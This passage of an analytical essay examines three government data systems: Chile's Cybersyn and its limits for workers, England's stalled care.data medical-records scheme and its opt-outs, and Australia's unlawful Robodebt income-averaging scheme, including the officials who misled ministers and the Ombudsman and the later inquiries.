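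Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina about a different routine. His office received the firms' figures every afternoon, ran them through the computer and sent the results to the control room at CORFO without first warning the interventors. In practice, CORFO could see a problem as soon as the factory's own manager could, as if the time limit were zero. The daily procedure therefore did nothing to stop CORFO's managers from interfering in factories, which Beer's rule was meant to do, though this doesn't prove that they interfered more than they would have otherwise.

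Even on paper, Cybersyn's design offered workers less than Beer's reply suggests. The freedom it protected belonged primarily to the interventor, whom the government had appointed. A rule that kept a ministry out of a factory for five days did not determine who made decisions inside it during that time. Critics who called Cybersyn technocratic, meaning that it put experts in charge, were concerned with who made those decisions.

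Good evidence supports their charge. The engineers had instructions to build the factory models with workers' committees, but according to Medina, they often talked down to the workers, or ignored them and dealt with the management. They also tended to play down the project's politics to avoid labour disputes. The team drew up training courses for workers, but these had not produced results when the project ended, and most workers never knew that Cybersyn existed. In April 1973 Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories, wrote to Beer that he had not seen "a single manager really motivated by the central concept". He thought that firms accepted the work as long as it gave them better tools for traditional management.

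The one exception is MADEMSA, an electrical appliance maker, where employees used the charted figures as a basis for bonuses and to encourage collective production. But this account comes from the factory's interventor, Raimundo Beca, who also headed the national computer agency, and the factory dropped Cybersyn when he left. If workers had made the system their own, it would probably have outlasted him.

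Beer conceded much of this. He wrote that a typical Chilean professional without strong left-wing convictions would treat a worker with some condescension, and that this had probably helped those who called the project technocratic. Beer wanted staff who believed in the politics, but Flores, as a politician, could not risk being accused of favouring his own side, so the project hired people for their skill regardless of their views. This was a defensible way to staff a public body, but it filled the project with engineers who had no particular reason to give workers power.

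By April 1973 Beer himself was warning that the tools "could become instruments of oppression" if others took them without the rest of his plan. His critics feared that a government would use Cybersyn to control people. He agreed that it could, but relied on the complete design to prevent it. Outsiders could not see that design, only a state that collected data from factories, a control room that looked like a film set, and a foreign expert in a hotel. Beer's assurances would have been more convincing if workers had been able to say from experience that the system left them alone, or that they had helped to set its limits, but very few could.

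### The coup

The bad press did some damage. The government gave up its public launch, and Beer nearly lost his position in April 1973, when an academic who had heard him in Brighton privately denounced him to the cabinet. The newspapers had been attacking Flores since December, which gave him another reason to keep his distance.

The work continued despite the criticism. After the October strike CORFO created a directorate to bring more industries into the system, and ministries and the central bank joined the telex network. On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Medina finds Allende's reasons unclear but suggests he may have been willing to try anything by then.

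There is no sign that voters turned on the government over Cybersyn either. In the congressional elections of March 1973, weeks after the *Qué Pasa* article, Popular Unity won 43 per cent of the vote, more than the 36 per cent Allende had received in 1970 but less than the coalition's 50 per cent in the municipal elections of 1971. Voters were preoccupied with shortages and strikes, so a half-built computer system is unlikely to have affected the result much.

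On 11 September the armed forces bombed the palace and overthrew the government, and Allende was dead by two in the afternoon. Members of the team carried project documents out of CORFO's headquarters. Officers tried several times to understand how Cybersyn worked, and when they failed they had the operations room dismantled. The coup's leaders were removing a socialist government, and the computer project ended as a result.

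Cybersyn might have failed even if Allende had stayed in office. Beer thought that if the government survived into 1974, it was inevitable that there would be a major confrontation with the established bureaucracy, including the left's own party establishment. Officials were already adopting the parts they liked, such as Cyberstride and the operations room, and leaving out whatever would have changed their organisation.

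## England's care.data scheme for medical records, 2013 to 2016

Unlike Cybersyn, which collected figures about factories, care.data would have collected medical records from almost everyone in England. Hospitals had reported every admission to a national database, Hospital Episode Statistics, since the 1980s. But about 90 per cent of patient care takes place outside hospital, according to Vezyridis and Timmons in *Understanding the care.data conundrum*, and most records of that care stayed with general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors). In 2013 NHS England announced that it would copy data from GPs' records every month and link it to the hospital data.

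Researchers had good reasons to want GP records linked to hospital records. A hospital database can show that a woman had a stroke, but not which drugs her GP had prescribed. With both records for millions of patients, researchers could check whether people taking a certain drug had more strokes than similar people who were not. Presser, Hruskova and colleagues, in *Care.data and access to UK health records*, report that supporters also expected to save lives by identifying surgical units with poor results. The NHS already credited its hospital data with helping to introduce bowel cancer screening in 2006. Piel, Parkes and colleagues (2018), in *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data*, cite a study by their own research unit that found higher risks of stroke and heart disease in neighbourhoods with loud aircraft noise near Heathrow.

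It is hard to say how many lives care.data would have saved, because databases such as QResearch already gave academics GP records. Those databases drew little protest, and they covered only practices that had chosen to take part. Care.data would have added national coverage, which matters most for studying rare diseases and comparing districts.

### From the surgery to an outside user

When a GP diagnoses a woman with diabetes, the practice's computer stores the diagnosis, her blood pressure and her prescription as codes. Under care.data, software called the General Practice Extraction Service would have sent these codes each month to the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), the national body for health data. It would also have sent her NHS number, date of birth, postcode and gender, but not her name, her street address or her doctor's free-text notes. It would have left out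 codes for HIV, abortion, fertility treatment and some other sensitive matters.

HSCIC needed the four identifiers to find the same woman in the hospital data. NHS England's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2014) describes the next steps. A computer would match the two records, and staff would look at them only occasionally, to check quality. HSCIC would store the identifiers apart from the clinical data and, where practicable, prevent any employee from seeing both. It would then strip the identifiers from the linked record. A pseudonym, a code that stands for one person, would let a researcher follow the woman's care over several years without learning who she was.

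HSCIC could release the data in three forms. "Green" data were totals and averages for large groups, and anyone could see them. "Amber" data had one pseudonymous record per patient, and only approved users could get them. "Red" data identified the patient.

People can still be identified from records that use pseudonyms. Someone who knows that a neighbour broke her wrist one March and had a baby the next June might find the single record that fits and read the rest of it. HSCIC acknowledged this risk. It could have reduced the danger in transit by having practices replace the identifiers before sending the data, but it doubted this would work across so many different computer systems.

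Universities, hospitals, think tanks, drug companies and other private firms could apply for data. An advisory group at HSCIC would check each applicant's purpose and security, and applicants would pay a fee to cover costs. NHS England planned at first to give amber data only to the bodies that plan and buy care. It would initially release red data only in exceptional circumstances such as a civil emergency, according to Digital Health's *Care.data safeguards detailed* (2014). Later, applicants for red data would need either the patient's consent or approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which lets the health secretary set confidentiality aside for medical purposes. Presser and colleagues found the criteria for approving a "research" purpose unclear, so a patient could not easily predict who would hold her record.

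The Health and Social Care Act 2012 had removed the need for patients' consent. It allowed NHS England to direct the Health and Social Care Information Centre to collect the data, and required GPs to supply them. But the Data Protection Act 1998 still required GPs to tell patients how their data would be used. In August 2013 GPs received a letter giving them eight weeks to do so. They risked breaking the 1998 act if they handed over the records of patients who had not heard of the scheme, and the 2012 act if they refused.

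### The right to object

In April 2013 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, promised that patients could object. His promise did not give them a legal right to do so, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said it could not regulate the promise. A later minister could have withdrawn it, as Sterckx, Rakic and colleagues (2015) point out in *You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection of our data*.

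NHS Digital's *Patient Objection Management DPN* defines two kinds of objection that patients could make. A type 1 objection stopped identifiable information from leaving the GP practice for anything except the patient's own care. A type 2 objection let the information go to HSCIC but stopped HSCIC from passing it on in identifiable form. Neither let a patient share data with a university but withhold it from an insurer.

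Officials also gave different accounts of what a type 1 objection would do. Davies (2014), writing for HSCIC, said it would extract only the number of such objections at each practice. But NHS England wrote in its privacy assessment that HSCIC would still receive these patients' clinical data, without identifiers. Sterckx and colleagues thought most people who had opted out would be surprised to learn this, since they would expect nobody to use their data at all.

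NHS England agreed to a £2 million publicity campaign in October 2013, after GPs complained that they had neither the time nor the money to inform everyone. Half the money went on a leaflet for every household, "Better information means better care", which arrived in January 2014. It explained the benefits of sharing data but not the risks, and it had no opt-out form, so patients who objected had to speak to their GP practice. An oversight panel advised that the leaflet was unfit for purpose, but by then it had gone to the printers.

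The Royal Mail delivered the leaflet unaddressed, sometimes tucked inside takeaway menus. Households that had refused junk mail did not get one, although the people in them were probably among those who cared most about privacy. In a BBC poll of 860 adults that February, 29 per cent remembered receiving it. *The care.data consensus?* (Hays and Daker-White, 2015) reports that in a show of hands at a conference of data protection officers in March, about half said they had not received the leaflet, and that the Information Commissioner had not received it either.

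HSCIC then failed to act on the type 2 objections that around 700,000 people had made. Digital Health's *Patient opt-outs actioned by January* (2015) reports that they waited nearly two years. HSCIC feared that applying the objections would disrupt the patients' own care, such as cancer screening and electronic prescriptions, according to UKAuthority's *HSCIC finds solution to removing details of people included on database despite objections*. Its caution about screening was reasonable, but it had offered people a choice before working out how to honour it. Meanwhile, it kept releasing objectors' hospital data, some of it for commercial use, as the campaign group medConfidential (2016) complained.

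The regulator found that HSCIC had broken data protection law, and in April 2016 HSCIC signed a formal undertaking to put this right. By that October it had checked 2.6 billion records and removed 61.7 million, according to Digital Health's *Opt outs have been honoured* (2016). PublicTechnology's *NHS Digital avoids regulatory action from ICO over data opt-out errors* reports that the regulator later decided to take no further action against HSCIC, which by then had changed its name to NHS Digital.

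### The pause and the earlier releases

On 18 February 2014, shortly before the first uploads, NHS England postponed the start of care.data from spring to autumn. Tim Kelsey, the director in charge, acknowledged that the scheme was on the verge of "a crisis in public trust".

News then spread that HSCIC's predecessor, the NHS Information Centre, had supplied hospital records to actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers. The actuaries combined the records, which covered 1997 to 2010, with credit ratings to advise insurers on pricing critical illness cover. They did not receive patients' names, so no insurer could look up a customer. Patients still had reason to object, because their records could help insurers charge more to people like them.

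The insurance story probably did more to prevent a restart than to bring about the pause, though writers often cite it as the cause. In the tweets that Hays and Daker-White collected, most of the discussion of private buyers comes in a batch captured on 24 February, after the pause. By then, people already distrusted commercial access and were angry about the leaflet, and GPs had revolted.

MPs on the Health Committee raised concerns on 25 February, and HSCIC asked Nick Partridge, one of its non-executive directors, to review the earlier data releases. Partridge's *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre* (2014) lists 3,059 releases between April 2005 and March 2013. Universities received 879, the health department and the NHS 827, and private firms 588. Private firms therefore received 19 per cent of the full list, though Vezyridis and Timmons write that more than half of the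 sampled releases went to private organisations. The total understates how often data was released, because it counts each of 591 medical research projects once, though some received new data every month.

Nobody could establish who had received two of the data releases. Nine research studies were receiving death records without the required approval. Three reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, held data under agreements that ran until 2015 and 2016, and HSCIC asked them to delete it.

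PwC, the accountants who did the detailed work for Partridge, reached a milder conclusion than he did. Their *Data Release Review* (2014) found no sign of "significant or systemic failings". They tested about a tenth of the releases and, where the data were identifiable or sensitive, found the necessary committee approval in 109 of 118 cases. But they could not confirm approval in any of the seven cases they tested involving hospital data that an outside contractor had handled before April 2009. Partridge concluded from the same evidence that it was unclear whether all the data had gone out for appropriate purposes. His reading seems fairer, because a body that keeps poor records cannot use them to show that it behaved well. The lack of any complaints about releases is also weak evidence of good conduct, because patients could hardly complain about releases they did not know of.

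In one of his nine recommendations, Partridge urged HSCIC to find a way for outsiders to analyse data on its systems, so that it would no longer have to send out copies. He apologised after MPs asked why there had been no apology (The BMJ, 2014). Parliament had meanwhile passed the Care Act 2014, which allowed data to be released only for providing health care or adult social care, or for promoting health. Sterckx and colleagues think this rules out releases to actuaries who set the terms of life insurance, but not to drug companies.

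### Closure without a single upload

In October 2014 NHS England chose four areas, with 265 practices and two million patients, to test better ways of informing people. The first trial was due to begin in Blackburn in June 2015. But HSCIC never collected GP records for care.data, as The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped but your health data could still be shared* explains.

On 6 July 2016, Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, published a review of data security and consent. She proposed a new opt-out and recommended that the government consider the future of care.data. NHS England closed the scheme the same day. The official explanation, in the NHS's *Review of health and care data security and consent*, was that her consent model went further than the one planned for care.data. This is true but incomplete, because Caldicott had not called for closure, and NHS England could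 have adopted her model and kept the programme. More likely, her review gave ministers a respectable reason to drop a scheme that had been stalled for more than two years and whose name had become a liability.

Public refusal therefore played a part in England, unlike in the Soviet Union or Chile. But its effect is hard to separate from that of resistance by GPs, whose representatives voted in July 2014 against continuing the scheme in its present form.

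### Who objected

Hays and Daker-White collected 9,895 tweets with the hashtag #caredata between 17 February and 7 March 2014. After removing 6,118 retweets and 240 spam tweets, they had 3,537 tweets by 904 contributors. They read these line by line and sorted them into 50 sub-themes under nine headings, including consent, trust, private companies and the failure of communication. Critical tweets far outnumbered supportive ones. But many critics liked the idea of a shared database, and supporters had several of the same complaints, especially about the scheme's publicity.

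The sample is a poor guide to national opinion. Five people wrote more than a fifth of the tweets, one of whom wrote 307, and the software missed about a third of the period. Only people who had heard of care.data could tweet about it, and in a survey that June more than 60 per cent of the public still did not know what it was. The study is better evidence of what informed people objected to than of how many objected.

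Piel and colleagues matched the counts of objections that NHS Digital published for each GP practice to postcodes and an index of deprivation. Type 2 objections rose from 2.17 per cent of registered patients in April 2016 to 2.39 per cent, or 1.4 million people, in December 2017. Another 1.8 million objections were type 1, though some people had probably made both. The type 2 rate was 9.06 per cent in Camden, in north London, and 1.04 per cent in nearby Kensington and Chelsea. The rate was lower in the most deprived areas. NHS Digital's own analysis of outpatients in 2015–16 found rates of 3.81 per cent among people in their seventies and 2.48 per cent among those in their twenties. The rate was 4.61 per cent for black patients, 2.87 for white and 1.91 for Asian.

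These figures also reflect some protest by doctors. In December 2017, 24 of 6,854 practices had type 2 opt-out rates above 50 per cent, and a handful regularly reported more objections than patients. Piel and colleagues doubt that all these patients had asked to opt out. Sterckx and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of more than 400 GPs in which 31 per cent said that, unless the scheme became opt-in, they would opt their patients out, although this was unlawful.

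The other 97 or 98 per cent of patients did not necessarily approve. Even if every type 2 objector in April 2016 were among the 29 per cent who remembered the leaflet, only about one in 13 of that group would have objected (2.17 ÷ 29 = 7.5 per cent). Some of the rest were surely content, and others never got round to objecting at the surgery.

Objections on this scale do limited damage to most research. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, imagined a study of ten million adults in which the rate of a rare cancer has risen from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With everyone's data, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. That chance falls to 78 per cent if 5 per cent of people opt out at random, and to 71 per cent if 20 per cent do.

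Bias is the more serious problem with opt-outs. If people with anxiety and people with a particular cancer are both more likely to opt out, the remaining data can show a false link between the two conditions. Researchers cannot correct for this properly because they know too little about the people who opted out. A local study in Camden would be especially vulnerable to this bias. The national opt-out rate roughly doubled, to about 5 per cent, when the government tried again to collect GP records in 2021.

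### Was it only bad communication?

NHS England said the pause was a chance to build understanding of the scheme's benefits, which implies that the scheme was sound but its publicity was poor. The leaflet is good evidence that the publicity was poor. Confusion was also widespread, and people on both sides got basic facts wrong. Some thought the scheme was meant to let doctors share the records of patients they were treating.

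GPs understood the scheme better than most people, yet in a January 2014 survey of 400 GPs, 41 per cent said they would opt out themselves. A GP in Lancashire said patients were willing at first because they thought emergency doctors would see their records. When the practice explained that non-medical people might also see the records and that drug researchers might use them, the patients tried to withdraw. This is only one doctor's account, but it suggests that a clearer leaflet might not have solved the problem.

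Carter and colleagues argue that the leaflet was a symptom of care.data's lack of a social licence, for which they give three reasons. First, patients did not get the signs of good faith that a careful consent process gives to research volunteers. Second, the scheme changed the GP's role from keeping patients' confidences to being obliged to pass them on every month. Third, it was unclear that the scheme served the public good, because its six official aims included economic growth alongside better care.

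Carter and colleagues also convincingly explain why officials misjudged the public. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences had argued that people would accept freer use of medical records than regulators allowed. But most of the evidence on patients' support for research came from people who had agreed to a particular study, often of a disease they had. Volunteering for a diabetes trial does not show that a patient would accept unnamed users receiving her whole record. They contrast England with Scotland, where researchers and officials built a similar system on public consultation.

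Vezyridis and Timmons start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In her view, privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the setting in which people gave it. To judge a new flow, one asks whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. A patient tells her GP about her drinking in confidence, so that he can treat her. Under care.data, the same fact could have gone from the GP to HSCIC and on to a company, under compulsion and partly to help the economy. Nissenbaum accepts that a new flow can be better than the old one, but it has to serve the purposes of the setting, here health care.

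This theory explains more clearly than the idea of a social licence why the public tolerated QResearch and similar databases. Like care.data, they took GP records without asking each patient, but practices joined voluntarily, patients had one simple opt-out, and the users were mostly academics.

The two accounts disagree about letting companies use the data. Carter and colleagues think a scheme can pursue economic growth and keep its social licence, as long as people trust those who oversee it. Vezyridis and Timmons expect people to resist insurers and marketing firms under almost any oversight, because these firms give nothing back to the NHS and can use the data against the sick. They are probably right about insurers. Drug companies are a harder case, since people object less to their data being used to develop drugs than to sell them. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, told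 Presser and colleagues that people will give data to his university but not to the drug company Glaxo, without realising that Cambridge would need Glaxo to bring a medicine to market.

*Resisting big data exploitations in public healthcare* reports interviews that Vezyridis and Timmons held in 2016 with 11 researchers, seven GPs and nine citizens who had opted out or campaigned against care.data. Some of the citizens said they might opt back in if the scheme improved. Vezyridis and Timmons conclude that opting out was a collective protest in defence of the NHS, not an attempt to enjoy the benefits of research without contributing. They recruited the citizens through the Twitter hashtag and a patient group's newsletter, so their conclusion may not apply to the million or more other people who objected.

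One of these citizens said that the anger was only partly about care.data. People had found out that the NHS had been passing on hospital data for 25 years.

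## Australia's Robodebt, 2015 to 2026

While care.data was stalled in England, Australia began billing people for supposed benefit overpayments under a scheme nicknamed Robodebt. The Department of Human Services ran it through Centrelink, the office that pays benefits, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law. The scheme used no AI, and its most important calculation was simple division.

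Australian law sets many benefits by the fortnight, so claimants told Centrelink every two weeks what they had earned, and their payment rose or fell accordingly. But employers reported their workers' pay to the tax office once a year. To compare the two records, the department needed fortnightly figures that the tax office did not have.

### From tax record to debt notice

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) described how the process worked. A computer took a person's pay from tax office records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in question, and compared the result with what she had reported at the time. If this suggested an overpayment, the system automatically sent her a letter saying that the tax office had different figures and that Centrelink would use them unless she confirmed or corrected her income by a set date.

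From July 2016 the department expected people to do this on a website. They needed payslips, bank statements or a statement from a former employer, often for jobs they had left years before. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the department pursued supposed overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

If a recipient sent nothing, or too little, the system treated her own reports as wrong and her earnings as the same every fortnight. It recalculated her benefit on that basis and sent a second letter stating the sum she owed and her right to a review. If she did not pay, the government could take the money from her tax refund or bank account, sue her, or add a penalty. It also passed debts to private collectors, who earned a commission on what they recovered.

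### How averaging invents a debt

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. While she is out of work, she claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in a fortnight. She truthfully reports no income for those fortnights and correctly receives $6,500 (13 × $500).

The tax office has a single figure for her year, $26,000. Averaging turns it into a debt:

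- assumed income = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- cut in benefit = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 a fortnight
- assumed entitlement = $500 − $450 = $50 a fortnight
- supposed overpayment = 13 × ($500 − $50) = $5,850

She owes nothing, but the government demands 90 per cent of the benefit she received. A 10 per cent penalty would add $585.

Averaging gives the right answer when pay is steady. If a man earns $300 every fortnight, his average is also $300, so any difference from what he reported is real. When pay varies, averaging can also miss an overpayment. Under the same rules, someone who earns $200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next is entitled to $450 and then $500, but averaging puts his entitlement at $500 both times. The large false debts fall on people who move in and out of work, as many people who claim benefits do.

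Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts its staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, but even a small one would put the wrong amount on a debt notice.

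### What officials stopped checking

Centrelink had always used income averaging, but seldom before 2015. Officers usually averaged a person's income only if the person agreed and there was other evidence that their pay had been steady. The department also had the legal power to obtain fortnightly salary records, so an officer who found a mismatch could look for the true figures. Ministers still defended Robodebt for years on the grounds that averaging was a long-standing practice.

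Robodebt removed most of this work. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that officials expected 867,000 "interventions" over three years but had the staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year. That was nearly ten times as many cases a year as officers could investigate, so the promised savings depended on leaving most of them uninvestigated.

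The burden of proof moved to the recipient, because a mismatch between two records was enough to create a debt unless she could disprove it. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), recognised this in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, and the Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) quotes his finding that the department had shifted "complex fact finding and data entry functions" to individuals. Recipients were much worse placed than the department to do this work, because a department can require an employer to hand over its records, while a former waitress may find that the café has closed.

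The department also treated a failure to respond as an admission of debt. It tested the process on 2,600 people in mid-2015, and about 60 per cent did not respond to its attempts to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the department's head, but her general manager for compliance, Mark Withnell, said it would not go to her.

In February 2017, after months of complaints, the government put an officer back into the process, who had to take a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. The debts were still unlawful, because the officer had no evidence of what the recipient had earned in any particular fortnight. Over the next three financial years, the department used averaging in between 52 and 66 per cent of its debt calculations. Human review is a common remedy for automated decisions, but it achieves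 little if the reviewer applies the same bad rule.

### The legal advice of 2014

The idea for Robodebt came from the compliance branch of Human Services, which was under pressure to find savings. In June 2014 the branch proposed wider use of averaging, citing a section of the Social Security Act that it thought allowed this. The section allowed a form of averaging only in specific circumstances, and the two officials who relied on it were not lawyers.

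Social Services asked its own lawyers, who advised in late 2014 that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 an official there repeated the objection in an email to Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, who later agreed that the advice was "unequivocal".

Human Services responded by changing the wording. Withnell cut every reference to averaging and to the need for new legislation from the proposal in a draft brief for Scott Morrison, the new social services minister. Social Services restored part of the warning, so the version Morrison signed on 20 February 2015 did state that the proposal required a change in the law. But the March submission to Cabinet ministers did not mention averaging. It included a false assurance that the department would not change how it assessed income, and stated that no legislation was required. Cabinet approved the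 scheme.

The legal warning was correct, came early, and reached the responsible minister. It failed mainly because the officials who knew about it wrote the submission for ministers who did not. Budget rules did not require departments to attach legal advice, and Social Services usually shared its advice only when asked. Changing the law would also have meant getting a bill through the Senate, with no guarantee of the savings Morrison wanted.

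### The Ombudsman's inquiry of 2017

By early 2017 the department was sending out about 20,000 letters a week. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) gives a reported error rate of 20 per cent, or 4,000 letters a week. This figure came from the department's own statement that about 80 per cent of its letters from the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics counted the rest as errors, and the department replied that a first letter was only a request for information. Both sides were arguing about the wrong group, because nobody had shown that the other 80 per cent owed the money.

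The government responded aggressively to the criticism. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, used information about individual recipients in the media, which the Royal Commission later called an abuse of power. In January 2017, 18 months after the scheme began, an acting secretary of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging, which the department had never obtained. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop work on the request because she feared that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. She also decided that the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers should not deliver a nearly finished report on the scheme's defects.

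The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government bodies, had begun an inquiry that month. When his office asked Social Services about the legal basis for averaging, Wilson withheld the 2014 advice. A lawyer in the department, under pressure from a colleague, had written new advice that accepted averaging as a last resort. The Ombudsman's staff then obtained the document that Morrison had signed in 2015, saw the reference to legislation, and asked again. This time Social Services handed over both pieces of advice, but falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the scheme to deal with the earlier concerns.

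Glenn's report in April criticised the scheme's planning, its website and its communication with the public. The department accepted all eight of his recommendations. But he also concluded that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt", as Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reports. It could do so only with the right fortnightly figures, which the scheme often lacked. Glenn also gave considerable weight to a letter in which the head of Social Services, Finn Pratt, assured him that the scheme met the legal requirements, although Pratt had not checked whether it did.

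The inquiry made the scheme harder to stop, because both departments kept citing its report as evidence that Robodebt was lawful. In early 2019 a new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, drafted a follow-up report with a section on legality. Campbell's successor at Human Services, Renée Leon, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that his comments could influence a court case. He removed the section. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported that the department had made significant progress. Days earlier, Leon had received legal advice that contradicted her assurance to Manthorpe, but she did not correct what she had told him.

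In 2017, Glenn's office asked the right question, but officials deceived it. The deception was a bigger problem than the ombudsman's inability to impose changes rather than just recommend them.

### Tribunal rulings that few people saw

By the end of May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions on recipients' appeals, as Murphy notes. In March that year Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He directed the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records. A lawyer at Human Services found no error in his reasoning, and the department did not appeal.

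Each ruling settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients could not cite them, and the department did not tell other tribunal members about them. The department also declined to appeal, which kept the issue out of the Federal Court. In an interview for the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Carney said the tribunal had dealt with just 0.05 per cent of the unlawful debts.

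Individual appeals are a reasonable remedy when officials make isolated mistakes, but Robodebt repeated the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. The department could lose every case that reached the tribunal and still keep the scheme going, as long as most people paid.

Carney published his argument in a journal in April 2018. It alarmed some officials at Social Services, who sought advice from the law firm Clayton Utz and received unfavourable draft advice in August. The department paid the firm's bill but never had it finalise the advice, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

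### The Federal Court cases of 2019

In February 2019 a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, asked the Federal Court to review her debt. The department recalculated it five days later, then tried to end the case without a ruling on averaging. The department now needed a legal defence, but in March government solicitors advised in a draft that Masterton had good prospects. They recommended asking senior counsel for an opinion, possibly the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. The department took five months to send the Solicitor-General the papers.

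Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. On 24 September the Solicitor-General gave an opinion against the scheme. Other counsel advised that the government had no arguable defence to Amato's claim. Stuart Robert, the responsible minister, did not learn of the Solicitor-General's opinion until 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. On 27 November the government agreed to a court declaration that Amato's debt was invalid.

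The government gave up averaging because it faced the prospect of losing in court. It did so before the Federal Court made its order, and the judge did not have to decide a contested case. Officials had been able to ignore a tribunal and mislead an ombudsman, but in court they had to defend averaging with legal arguments, and their own lawyers had none. The Prime Minister of Australia has since said that the scheme ended after the court found it unlawful, which is true only of its complete closure in June 2020.

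Robodebt comes closer than the Soviet or Chilean projects to a system that lost its legitimacy. Recipients knew about it once the letters arrived, and most probably accepted that a government may reclaim money it has overpaid. Yet years of loud public criticism did not stop the averaging. The recipients were often poor, and ministers evidently thought other voters would approve. Morrison had promised in 2015 to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", though the Royal Commission later found that welfare fraud was minuscule.

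The loss of trust did not close the scheme, but a Senate committee concluded in *Accountability and justice* that Robodebt had made people less willing to engage with government services and trust them.

### Counting the debts and the savings

Published totals differ because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $1.763 billion, about 433,000 people | Debts that the government unlawfully based on averaged income, and later withdrew |
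| $751 million, about 381,000 people | The part of those debts that it collected, and later promised to refund |
| About 648,000 people | Everyone in the class action, including some 202,000 whose final debts did not rest on averaging |
| $4.772 billion | Savings that the government budgeted for between 2014–15 and 2021–22 |
| $406 million | Estimated savings over the same years |
| $971 million | Estimated cost of setting up, running, suspending and winding back the scheme |
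| $565 million | Net cost, after subtracting the savings |

Politicians have used higher counts of victims than the court. At a press conference in July 2023 (*Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*), Shorten, the minister for government services, mentioned the 433,000 people identified in court and "tens of thousands of others". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said 526,000 but linked that number to the same $1.76 billion. Neither explained the difference, so the court's figure is safer for debts based on averaging.

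Some recipients had in fact been overpaid, and the government argued in the class action that it could keep their money for that reason, even though it had calculated the debts unlawfully. Nobody has established how much of the $1.763 billion people owed, so it would be wrong to describe the whole sum as invented, as Carney and others come close to doing.

The first savings forecast, in the May 2015 budget, was $1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly from Robodebt. Later budgets expanded the scheme, which raised the forecast to $4.772 billion. The government achieved less than 9 per cent of that. It had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and when the website failed it had to hire many temporary staff to answer calls.

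### The Royal Commission and the corruption inquiry

Albanese's government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, in August 2022. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, delivered her report on 7 July 2023. She heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts, and she knew of a third death that appeared to result from a letter. She was confident there had been others, but accepted that nobody could reliably count them.

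Her findings cover ministers and officials. As the Attorney-General's Department summarises them, Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make an obvious inquiry. In February he had signed a document that called for new legislation, but the proposal he put forward in March supposedly needed none. Campbell knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Robert publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics he knew could not be right. Holmes was less critical of Marise Payne, the human services minister in 2015, because she thought Payne was entitled to rely on her department's assurances.

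The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several concern automated decisions, including publishing the rules and algorithms behind them and having a body audit those decisions. These recommendations fed into later work on law reform.

Holmes also wrote a sealed chapter that referred individuals to other authorities. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission: Morrison, Campbell, Withnell, Wilson and two other senior officials, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino (Canberra Daily, *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*). The commission took evidence from more than 40 witnesses and published its findings on 11 March 2026. It found that Withnell engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials during the preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that Wilson did so by intentionally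 misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026).

The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that key admissions they made to the commission were not admissible in a criminal trial, and that the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. An inquiry that can compel people to answer questions may learn more than a police investigation but obtain evidence that prosecutors cannot use.

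The two inquiries applied different tests, so the second does not overturn the first. The corruption commission asked whether each person's conduct was corrupt under its act. Holmes asked more broadly who had failed in their duties, and a minister can neglect his duty without being corrupt.

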